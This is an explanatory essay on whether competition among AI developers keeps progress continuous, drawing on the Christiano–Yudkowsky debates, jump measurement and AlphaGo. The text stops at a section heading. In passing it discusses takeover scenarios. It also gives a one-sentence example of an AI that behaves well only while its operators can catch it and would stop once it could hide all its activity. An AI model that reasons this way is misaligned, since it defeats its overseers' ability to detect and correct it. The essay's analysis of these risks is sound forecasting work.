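# Competition, investment and the efficient-market argument for continuous AI progress

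## What continuous progress means and where the competition argument comes from

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to improve in many small steps, while others expect at least one very large step, in which a single research group builds something far better than anything before it. An economic argument for small steps is that when many rivals want the same gain, somebody takes the first profitable fraction of it early, leaving little for a later discoverer to take all at once. People usually compare this to the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can count on finding easy profits. Traders who spot an underpriced share buy it, which raises the price until the share is no longer a bargain.

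Suppose a new training method would let a company build a given AI model for a tenth of what it costs now, but takes five years to develop fully. After the first year, researchers have a crude version that saves 15%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on training adopts this version immediately because it saves $150 million a year. Its rivals copy the method or find their own improvement on it. By the fifth year, companies already have most of the saving, and the last piece of the method adds only a little. If a single laboratory had worked on the method alone, without hurrying, and kept it secret until it was finished, costs would have fallen tenfold overnight.

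All of this assumes that a fifth of the method produces some of the saving. Much of the disagreement is about whether this is true for AI.

### The debate since 2008

The argument grew out of a dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no identifiable day when industrialization happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in somewhere between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.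 Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. That prediction now looks wrong because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, so the gradualists needed an argument that did not depend on it.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for continuous progress on the grounds that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody builds the very powerful one. He and Yudkowsky debated this in the autumn of 2021, first in written comments and then in a few hours of live chat. Yudkowsky replied that a design with nearly all of the right ideas can have almost none of the effect of the finished one. Neither position is as absolute as the labels suggest, and Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

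The competition argument was partly a reply to an apparent counterexample, the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at technology, so large gains could go unrealized for a very long time, whereas people who build AI constantly look for such gains. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a survey of the arguments by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, includes a similar reply. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind. Some people expect a jump because bigger brains seem to bring disproportionate gains in ability, and bigger computers might do the same. AI Impacts answers that if adding hardware is such a cheap way to improve performance, developers should already be using enormous amounts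 of it by the time AGI is near.

### How to measure a jump

Progress is continuous when no single advance is worth many years of progress at the previous rate. An advance that is worth that much is called a discontinuity, or jump, and its size is the number of years of progress it is worth. For example, if a metric has been improving by 2 units a year and one advance adds 40 units, the jump is 40 ÷ 2 = 20 years.

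AI Impacts uses this measure and illustrates it with computer chess. In the records of SSDF, a Swedish association that rates chess programs, the best rating rose in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress. That jump is noticeable but small compared with the largest in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten robust jumps, each of more than a century's worth of earlier progress.

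Dividing a jump by the previous rate of progress requires an estimate of that rate. AI Impacts generally fitted either a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier data, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and the choice can change the result greatly. Suppose a metric doubles every two years, going from 100 to 800 in six years, and one advance then takes it to 25,600. That is five more doublings, so measured against the exponential curve the jump represents ten years of progress. A straight line through the same six years gives a rate of about 117 units a year, which makes the jump more than 200 years. A claim that a system was "decades ahead of trend" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which trend was used. Many measures of computing grow roughly exponentially, so the smaller figure will often be the sensible one for AI.

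The measure also breaks down when a quantity starts at zero. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets these cases aside, arguing that any important first step should also show up in some broader metric that people were already improving. For example, an AI with a wholly new skill that transformed the economy would cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit. This seems right for most inventions, but it depends heavily on picking the right broad metric.

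Yudkowsky's side argues that progress can only be called continuous on a particular measure, and that smooth progress on a technical measure doesn't guarantee smooth consequences. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, while people can observe it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. A historian who later found the right scale would draw a perfectly regular curve through both years.

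Discussions of AI often refer to two technical measures, compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a given level of AI performance needs less compute. In a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson combined the two into "effective compute". A developer that doubles its compute and finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result quadruples its effective compute. A jump in effective compute could come from a sudden purchase of hardware or a sudden algorithmic insight.

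### Jumps, speed and parity

The companies that matter most for the competition argument are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Whether the leading developer's progress has jumps, how fast that progress is, and whether rivals keep up with the leader are separate questions, but people often answer one and believe they have answered the others.

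Progress can be fast and still continuous. Generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique for making images, produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018. Researchers got there through a series of papers, each making modest changes to the one before and usually using more compute. The same could happen on a much larger scale if AI speeds up AI research. AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, even if the people living through it could hardly distinguish it from one.

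Continuous progress can therefore be very fast, which the older vocabulary of "slow" and "fast" takeoffs obscures. According to AI Impacts' summary, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano also used the word "slow", but he meant that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling in about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in recorded history. Davidson also estimates a fast transition, of about three years from AI that could do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to AI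 that could do all of it.

Continuous progress might even bring human-level AI sooner. If weaker AI systems speed up research before anyone reaches human level, people will reach it earlier than they would have without that help, given the same underlying difficulty. This explains the title of the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, whose main concern is that readers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off.

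Parity is independent of both of the others. Suppose a university group publishes an improvement worth ten years of progress, and every frontier developer is using it within a month. The field's curve has a jump, but nobody has pulled ahead. Now suppose two developers are both on perfectly smooth curves, with one exactly a year behind. While capability (on some suitable scale) doubles every year, the leader's systems are twice as good. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, and the follower still trails by a year, the leader's systems are 2¹², or about 4,000, times as good, even though neither curve has a jump. Rifles are a less extreme example from history. They improved gradually, and the nations that could make them still gained a great military advantage over those that could not.

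*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table of forecasters' views, shows the same separation. Yudkowsky's scenario has an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI in a runaway loop), a discontinuity, and one project that gets massively ahead. Christiano's has only the explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo's has an explosion and one project massively ahead but no discontinuity, although according to a note in the table he has several scenarios in mind. The table defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, which makes parity part of the definition. The definition by years of progress keeps the two separate, which the competition argument needs because its premise is parity (rivals are close enough to take partial gains from one another) and its conclusion is continuity (the leading curve has no large jumps). The argument puts no limit on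 the speed of progress, and rivalry should, if anything, make the curve steeper.

### Warning time and control

Whether progress is continuous matters in practice mostly because it affects how much warning people get and who gains power. AI Impacts lists three things that a jump on the way to AGI would make more likely: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage (enough of a lead to get its way against everyone else), a single deployment that matters more than all the others, and sudden surprises in general. It says the first two arguably require a large jump, so the case for preparing for them depends on how likely such a jump is. The smooth but widening lead described above is a reason to doubt that a large jump is strictly required.

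If progress is continuous, people can work with systems slightly below the dangerous level before they face dangerous ones. They can test these systems, watch how they fail, and show governments concrete evidence. They may also be able to use each generation of AI to help check the next, which is a reasonable plan when the newer system is only a little more capable than its overseer. After a jump, the newer system could be vastly more capable, which would make this a poor plan, and existing safety methods would have to work on a kind of system that nobody has tried them on.

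It is less clear which kind of takeoff is better for control. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that a gradual takeoff offers many chances to affect events, but nobody can steer them because the outcome depends on ordinary competition among states and large companies. In a sudden takeoff, whoever has the first such AI controls the process, which is alarming if they are careless and a strange opportunity if they are not. People who expect gradual progress will therefore put more effort into policy and institutions, while those who expect a jump will want the technical problems solved beforehand.

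A smooth curve also doesn't guarantee that anyone will heed the warning. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* separates the steepness of the curve from clock time and considers what each combination would mean for people trying to respond. A jump might itself alert people, though possibly too late to help. If progress is continuous and slow, people may get used to each change and fail to notice how far things have gone. If progress is continuous but takes very little calendar time, a company or government that keeps its work secret for a few months might get far enough ahead that others could no longer stop it.

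## The case that competition keeps AI progress continuous

Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* begins with an ordinary fact about inventions, which is that a poor version of something is usually easier to make than a good one. Applied to AI, it runs as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the very powerful AI.
2. The slightly worse version is almost as valuable.
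3. Many people are trying to build such systems.
4. Therefore somebody will build the slightly worse version first.

The slightly worse version has a weaker predecessor for the same reasons, and so on back to today's AI. Christiano uses "almost as valuable" to mean that the weaker system would bring nearly the same economic growth and military power. He expects AI that raises growth to 50% a year to come before AI that raises it to 100%, probably by years. He thinks the principle has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the largest exception.

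Competition matters because a single developer might skip the weaker version to save money or keep its work secret. When there are many developers, the weaker version goes unbuilt only if all of them skip it. If each has an 80% chance of skipping it and they decide independently, the chance that everybody does is 33% with five developers and about 1% with twenty. (If they copy one another's decisions, twenty may be little better than one.)

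The argument is about the best system in existence, so it allows individual projects to improve suddenly. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that only starts working once somebody tells its makers about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it at the frontier, because developers there have already taken the easy gains. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he added that the more people have searched an area, the more work it probably takes to do much better, and that this pattern looks very strong in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

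### Who pays for the weaker system

Christiano supports the second and third premises by arguing that if somebody can raise X dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising X/2 dollars to train one that would only transform the world. His reason is that investors in the earlier AI would have collected six months of enormous profits.

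Suppose a developer can raise $10 billion in July to build an AI system, and a rival could have raised $5 billion for a weaker one in January. If the weaker system earns $2 billion a month, it brings in $12 billion by July, and the $7 billion profit would pay for most of the stronger system. By the same reasoning, someone could have preempted the January system with a $2.5 billion one the previous July. Three years before the $10 billion system, the cost is about $156 million. The result is a series of systems, each costing twice as much as the one before, rather than one giant purchase, although spending still quadruples every year.

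Investors don't have to be certain that the weaker system will work. If it costs $5 billion and would earn $12 billion, they break even at about a 42% chance of success. But if it would earn only $500 million a month, it would bring in just $3 billion by July. Unless it kept earning after the stronger system arrived, investors would lose money even if it worked perfectly, and nobody would have a reason to build it. The argument therefore works only if the weaker system is worth a good fraction of what the stronger one is worth.

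Christiano makes the same point about military power. If an AI would give its developer a decisive strategic advantage, somebody else could have spent less earlier, gained a large military advantage, and used it to take the developer's property. Similarly, he expects that if some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done so first.

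This kind of continuity may not give people much time. Christiano suggested to Yudkowsky that AI might at some point double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first.

### Why usefulness should improve smoothly

The essay also argues that a quantity is unlikely to jump when people are working directly on it, because they take improvements as they find them and leave few to arrive all at once. But a quantity that nobody is working on can change abruptly as a side effect of something else.

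A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post that examines this part of Christiano's case, illustrates this with an imaginary physicist. Somebody who studies physics for years picks up a lot of mathematics, so when they later need abstract algebra for research on general relativity, they learn it much faster than a beginner would. Their ability in algebra would jump while their ability in physics improved steadily, because physics is what they were trying to learn.

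Christiano applies the same idea to chimpanzees when he replies that evolution wasn't selecting them for skill at technology. Natural selection favored animals that left more descendants, and it acted mainly on individuals. Passing knowledge to the next generation is enormously valuable to a group over thousands of years, but the individual who does it gains almost nothing. Evolution also can't select for skills on the basis that they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. Because AI developers do select for usefulness, Christiano expects the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

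He also considers how much the sudden rise of humans could raise the probability that intelligence is lumpy, meaning that small changes in design can produce huge changes in ability. Suppose somebody starts with a 20% probability that intelligence is lumpy, and thinks that even if it is smooth, there was a 50% chance that evolution would produce a sudden rise anyway, for the reasons Christiano gives. Then the evidence is at most 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times as likely if intelligence is lumpy as if it is smooth. The odds go from 1:4 to at most 1:2, so the probability rises from 20% to no more than 33%. The less plausible Christiano's explanation was to begin with, the more the probability can rise. If his explanation had only a 10% chance of being right, the same evidence could raise the probability to 71%.

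*Continuing the takeoffs debate* only partly supports that account. Its author considers why other animals lack culture and gives 45% to an explanation that suits Christiano: culture needs several participants (a speaker is no use without a listener), so selection on individuals tends to miss it. The author gives 40% to the possibility that culture is naturally worth little until a species is good at copying. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, somebody gets it wrong about once in every ten copies. At 95%, the error comes about once in every twenty, so the skill lasts about twice as long and people have more time to improve it. In that case, even a breeder selecting monkeys for civilization might see little progress for a long time and then a lot. The author describes the 45% and 40% estimates as very rough. Another commenter notes that some skills, such as catching a fish,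 are easier to copy than others, such as building a house. The number of skills a species can pass on might therefore rise gradually even if the lifespan of each one rises sharply.

Yudkowsky's objection is harder to answer. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it got from a chimpanzee-like ancestor to humans by adding fairly few genes, so a small addition to some designs can bring ability across a vast range of tasks. AI researchers might find such an addition too. Christiano has a good explanation of why evolution didn't produce this ability gradually, but it doesn't show that there is a gradual route for people to find.

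### Generality as a trade-off

Christiano's answer is partly that developers can get generality earlier by accepting slower or more expensive systems, and he argues that they will do so if generality is so useful. AI would then become general gradually, rather than staying narrow until it crosses some threshold after which it can learn to do anything. At any moment developers can choose among designs, some fast and narrow, others slow and general. The best compromises available form a frontier, which research moves outward a little at a time.

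Suppose the first AI that can do any office job costs $1,000 for work that a person does for $100. Hardly anybody would use it, except perhaps for urgent work when no person is available. If its cost halves every six months, it becomes cheaper than a person after about 20 months. So even if the general ability appeared on a single day, its economic effect would build up over almost two years.

In 2018 Christiano suspected that researchers could already build AI that would keep learning without limit, given enough time. He thought they hadn't because such a system would be very slow and generality wasn't yet important to performance. He said this argument was too complicated to set out and that his case didn't depend on it.

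Yudkowsky found it very plausible that generality would first appear in a crude system, less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. He asked what would happen when somebody saw the exciting result and gave the project 100 times as much compute. The office example and Christiano's funding argument depend on each other here. The slow decline in cost in the office example assumes that nobody can buy a far better version straight away. The funding argument is meant to rule out such a purchase, since developers would already be spending about as much as the technology justified.

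### Many parts and many small innovations

A 2025 Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety also treats large jumps as rare in domains that people have heavily optimized. It distinguishes complementary subproblems, where progress on one is worth little without progress on the others, from substitutable ones, where a gain on one can make up for weakness in another.

Suppose an AI system depends on three parts, each with a score of 10. If the parts are perfect complements, the system is only as good as its weakest part, so a breakthrough that takes one part from 10 to 100 leaves the whole system at 10. If they are perfect substitutes and the system's score is their average, the same breakthrough raises it from 10 to 40. Complementary parts therefore protect against jumps when they are at similar levels, but they make jumps larger when one part lags far behind. If the parts score 100, 100 and 10,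 raising the weakest to 100 makes the system ten times as good.

Competition makes that last case less likely, provided that developers can tell which part is weak. They gain more by improving that part than by improving either of the other two, so they should shift effort to it long before the gap becomes so wide. If the parts can substitute for one another, progress stays continuous only if no single part has a huge breakthrough.

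Hanson goes further, arguing that progress is the sum of many small innovations. Suppose AI performance doubles every year and each innovation improves it by 1%. It takes about 70 innovations to double performance, so each equals about five days of progress. An exceptional innovation that improved performance by 20% would equal about three months. A single innovation would have to multiply performance by 1,024 to equal ten years of progress.

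If Hanson is right, continuity depends much less on rivalry. Even a monopolist would advance in small steps, because there would be no large ones to take, and a company trying to pull far ahead would need dozens of secrets. Christiano's argument allows for large gains but assumes that somebody will capture part of each one early. He thinks his conclusion doesn't require Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that AI will be messy and have many parts.

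The evidence for Hanson's view is mixed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points to British GDP, which rose in a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution. Many small innovations would produce such a curve, but GDP combines so many industries that it might look smooth even if a few of them had jumped. Hanson also expected separate AI systems for separate domains, and Yudkowsky thinks AI has already refuted him, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do many kinds of task with text. This counts against separate systems but doesn't show how large the innovations behind GPT-3 were. The best candidate for a large one is the transformer, GPT-3's neural network design. Christiano thought that transformers helped significantly but weren't a huge jump compared with the gains from continuing to make models bigger, though he admitted that he had only one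 good graph in mind.

### What the premises need

A slightly worse version is nearly always easier to build in some sense, but the argument also requires that people can build it well before the better one. Yudkowsky points out that the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor that almost could, which was the same reactor an hour earlier. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. Nobody could have earned six months of profits from either predecessor, because the almost-working reactor existed for only an hour and the prototypes didn't fly.

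The weaker version is almost as valuable only if there is no threshold just above it. In a reactor where each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, a single neutron starts a chain of about 1,000 before the reaction dies out. If the figure is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons after 10,000 generations, and the number is still growing. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold. Christiano replies that human researchers already keep AI progress going, so AI would add to existing growth and would overtake the researchers when it was about as fast as they are. This seems right if AI does the same kind of work as the researchers and gradually does more of it. It is much less reassuring if earlier systems contribute nothing to the important improvement. For competition to keep progress continuous, the owner of the weaker version must also be able to sell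 it, which regulators may not allow.

For competition to keep progress continuous, the many people working on AI must be looking in roughly the right place and already spending heavily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and predicts long periods in which they look in the wrong direction. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected this to reach trillions. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending leaped from $100 billion in the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. He similarly attributed the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory entering a field where a single programmer had held the record.

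Finally, the argument requires people to use weaker versions of AI once they exist. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. AI could become much better at research during the delay without making research faster, and all of the accumulated gain would take effect when the restriction ended.

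## The case that competitors can leave large AI gains unfound

Competition removes an easy gain only if somebody is both able to take it and rewarded for doing so. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about situations in which no one meets both conditions. Little of the book concerns AI, but it helps explain why he doubts that developers will have found the large gains by the time those gains matter.

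### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate systems

Yudkowsky distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse. A price is efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict its average change. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10 tomorrow, a 20% chance of falling by $15, and a 50% chance of staying the same. The expected change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = $0, so you can't expect to profit from trading it, even though the price may move sharply.

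A market is inexploitable if nobody can make money from its errors, even when the errors are predictable. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who wrongly believe that prices can only rise. The buyers bid against one another until half of them give up. Professional investors may know that prices will fall, but they can't borrow a house, sell it, and buy it back more cheaply later, as they could with a share. They can only stay away, so the houses remain overpriced.

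Adequacy concerns improvements rather than prices. A health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to do so. It is inadequate if such opportunities remain, even if many people in the system want someone to take them.

A system can be fiercely competitive and still miss large gains. Academics compete for publications and grants, so no one may take on a project that would save many lives but produce few of either. Competition between AI developers therefore doesn't show that they have found the large gains. Whether they have depends on what the developers and their employees are competing for.

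### Why valuable improvements stay unmade

Yudkowsky's main example is the feeding of newborn babies whose digestive systems don't work. Hospitals feed them through a vein, and for decades the standard American mixture took its fat from soybean oil, which lacks some of the fats in breast milk. Many of these babies suffered liver damage. In one comparison of babies who already had it, 18 of the 49 on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, against 4 of the 42 on fish oil. In 2012 only one American hospital could provide the better mixture, and selling it across state lines was illegal. Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* later checked the blog's own account of these events, mainly against a speech by the pharmacist who did most to get the fish-oil product approved, and found it basically true, with a few details wrong.

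Yudkowsky gives three causes for failures like this. One is that the people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well. A large study could have settled whether soybean oil was harming babies, but scientists give most of the credit to whoever first suggests an effect, so the people who ran and funded the study would have gained little. He thinks Japan's central bank gave up trillions of dollars of growth because its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew and nobody else had the power to correct them.

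Another cause is that people with the right information can't convey it convincingly. Somebody who warns that hospitals are harming babies sounds much like anyone else raising an alarm. Sellers of good used cars have the same problem. If a good car is worth $10,000, a buyer who can't tell it from a bad one may offer only $8,000. Some owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which leaves a higher proportion of bad ones on the market.

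The remaining cause is a bad equilibrium, in which everyone would be better off if they all changed together but nobody gains by changing alone. A scientist who adopts better statistical methods that the prestigious journals don't accept will have trouble publishing, and universities hire people who publish in those journals.

Yudkowsky's second example of a bad equilibrium, and the one closest to AI, is venture capital. Startups raise money in several rounds and usually fail if they can't complete one. Suppose investors come to believe that successful founders have red hair. An early investor who knows this is nonsense will still turn down a blonde founder, because later investors would refuse her. The later investors may also know it is nonsense and refuse for the same reason. An unfashionable approach to AI could go unfunded in the same way, even if most investors privately thought it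 promising.

The other two causes could operate inside a large AI company. Suppose a research manager could spend $20 million on a method that has a 2% chance of saving the company $10 billion. The expected saving is $200 million, ten times the cost, but a smaller, safer project may be better for the manager's career because this one has a 98% chance of failing. A researcher who is sure that the method works may also be unable to persuade an executive who hears similar claims every week.

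Stories like these are easy to tell about any institution, so they are weak evidence on their own. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that a sloppy reasoner will find inadequacy whether or not it is there. His three causes make it believable that large gains in AI could go unused for years, but we'd need other evidence to think that they do.

A jump also requires somebody to eventually take the whole gain at once. Yudkowsky thinks badly broken systems are usually hard for individuals to fix, so many neglected gains presumably stay neglected. The person most likely to cause a jump is somebody with plenty of money and unusual aims, who can ignore the incentives that held everybody else back.

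### Precursors, prototypes and products

Yudkowsky's 2021 objection that a nearly complete design can have almost no effect depends on how the design's ideas combine. Suppose an earlier system contains 19 of the 20 ideas in a later one. If each idea makes the system 50% better, the earlier system performs two-thirds as well as the later one and is still worth selling. But if a system needs all 20 ideas to work at all, the earlier one does nothing.

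A small difference in ability can also cause a large difference in behavior. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it misbehaving, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything.

He asked for historical examples of nearly complete precursors that had even a tenth of the effect of what followed, and said he had trouble thinking of a clear one. He knew of no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

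Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, resumed the debate a week later. Christiano answered that new inventions generally start out too weak to matter. The Wright brothers' aircraft had to become much better before it was important, and as it improved, aviation became more like an industry. He thought this was closely related to why so few people had been working on flight. On this view, the Wright Flyer was itself the weak predecessor of a useful aircraft. Bitcoin fits the same pattern, since it was worth almost nothing when it appeared in 2009. Amazon is harder to judge because online retail favors whichever company is already largest, so Amazon's value is weak evidence of how far ahead its ideas were.

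Christiano described the disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". He saw deep learning as a typical industry that was growing fast and becoming more predictable. In his view, a new idea was increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. Yudkowsky was thinking of a single invention that would bypass the economy. He also said he expected AGI to be different from coal, nuclear weapons and other earlier technologies. If it is, the Wright Flyer and Bitcoin aren't strong evidence about it either.

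An important difference between AI and early aircraft is that a laboratory with an exciting AI prototype can quickly buy far more compute for it. Yudkowsky added that no board of directors would have made the same investment in the slightly worse system that came before, because it wouldn't have produced the exciting result.

He also expected prototypes to be far ahead of products, because selling a product often requires permission as well as the ability to make it. Designing a vaccine already takes only about a day, and most of the delay comes afterwards, so an AI that does it in an hour would help very little. A self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is worth almost nothing. A laboratory could therefore have an enormously powerful system before anyone had made much money from weaker ones, and fewer rivals would have entered the field without those profits to attract them.

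Cotra and Christiano replied that large parts of the economy don't face these barriers. As Christiano and colleagues discussed, companies can use AI to improve chips, software, factories and shipping without asking a medical regulator or selling anything to the public. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that if he had to bet on a product whose income would jump, he would choose something relatively unregulated, such as Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Regulation is thus a good explanation for why AI might be slow to change medicine or housing, but a much poorer one for why nobody would profit from AI that writes software, the kind most likely to help build better AI.

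Yudkowsky also doubted that investors look far enough ahead. Markets around Evergrande, a Chinese property company, fell sharply in September 2021, several weeks after he had read about its troubles. He thought markets had been late to react to Covid as well. Since far more people can trade shares than can build advanced AI, he saw no reason to expect investment in AI to be earlier or smoother. Christiano pointed out that the overall market had fallen only 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he meant the swings around Evergrande itself. But even an efficient price can fall sharply when bad news arrives, as he had explained in his own book. The example supports him only if traders could have predicted the fall, and the fact that he had read about the company's troubles doesn't show that they could.

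### What AlphaGo shows

Go is the counterexample with the best data. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. Yudkowsky wrote in January 2016 that this performance was at least a decade ahead of trend.

Christiano worked through the figures in 2021 and at first thought the jump was smaller. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 (a stone is roughly the gap between neighboring amateur ranks). The AlphaGo that beat the European champion was four or five stones better than the best programs of about four years earlier, which is close to the old rate. Most of the jump came later, with AlphaZero, a successor that learned without human games. By DeepMind's figures, it was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that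 is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the earlier trend.

AlphaZero also used more computing power during play, which Christiano thought was worth at least two years. Ratings based on a program playing itself also tend to exaggerate differences. His estimate of the jump rose from about five years to a final best guess of ten. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure with hindsight to make the progress look smooth, but Christiano's graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. Ten years is a substantial jump, although several versions of the program contributed to it.

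Christiano's explanation was that there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go" before DeepMind took it up. This fits the argument of *Inadequate Equilibria* surprisingly well. Strong Go programs earned little money, so the gain remained available until a rich company wanted it for other reasons.

Yudkowsky's other example from DeepMind, AlphaFold 2, predicts the shapes of proteins. It did far better than specialists expected, and he thought DeepMind alone knew how to combine so many existing techniques. Christiano admitted he didn't know what the program was good for or how many people had been working on the problem, and guessed that its value was small. Its scientific value was clearly large, since two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but that doesn't show how hard rival AI laboratories had been trying to solve the problem.

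Both men could therefore accept that neglected areas contain large gains, but they disagreed about whether the key to AGI might be in one. Yudkowsky thought it could be on a "weird outskirt" of AI, where somebody might invest $1 billion before anybody else had invested $100 million, even if companies were spending trillions on AI as a whole. Christiano found this unlikely, because a technique that helped with general problem-solving should also help with other uses of machine learning, so people would already be using it.

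In a later comment on the debate, Christiano said he found a fast takeoff more plausible if it came from various frictions. The question would then mostly be "how close we are to various kinds of efficient frontiers" (the best anybody could do with the available resources) and where each side expected civilization to be adequate.

### A small team with a different paradigm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes one such area at the edge of the field in "Foom and Doom" (2025). He expects the most powerful AI to come from a different paradigm from today's, closer to the way the human brain learns. Once such a system starts to look impressive, he thinks superintelligence will take no more than about 30 further person-years of research, which a team of 15 could do in two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

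Byrnes believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that a system without it would do little that existing AI can't. Large language models learn by imitating human writing, so they pick up useful skills long before they can match an expert. A brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. He thinks getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that takes very little more. If researchers got stuck, they could also look for the missing details in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

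He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat, which became popular in 2025. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but companies weren't spending billions of dollars a year trying to improve suitcases.

Readers who replied to Byrnes argued that the new paradigm would also have weaker versions first. It might begin a thousand times less efficient than the brain and run only on an enormous computer cluster, yet still do some tasks better than people. Developers might make early versions more useful by combining them with language models or training them partly by imitation. One reader estimated from DeepMind's Go programs that getting from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to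 300 times as much compute. A small team would struggle to get that much, but a company that had already built huge data centers for language models might not.

Another reply appeals to evolution, which improves animals through changes that are each useful on their own. If the brain depends on 20 separate innovations, a machine with a few of them should already be worth something, and finding the rest could take years. The objection is that a finished design can be harder to copy in stages than it was to evolve. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

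Byrnes accepts that there will be weaker versions of the new system but thinks they won't do anything impressive that language models can't. This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument, which depends on the weaker versions being worth paying for. The better language models become, the longer a rival paradigm can improve without being worth anything to customers. Byrnes also doubts that adding parts of the new system to a language model would solve this problem. He expects the most important part to be something like the brain's cortex, and thinks AI researchers already know about the other parts or have no use for them.

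He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. One of his critics noted that this comparison suggests language models will do a substantial share of human work before anything overtakes them, and that overtaking them will take a year or two and vast amounts of compute. AlphaGo did leave the earlier programs far behind, but a large laboratory owned by Google built it.

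## What the efficient-market hypothesis requires and how much of it applies to research

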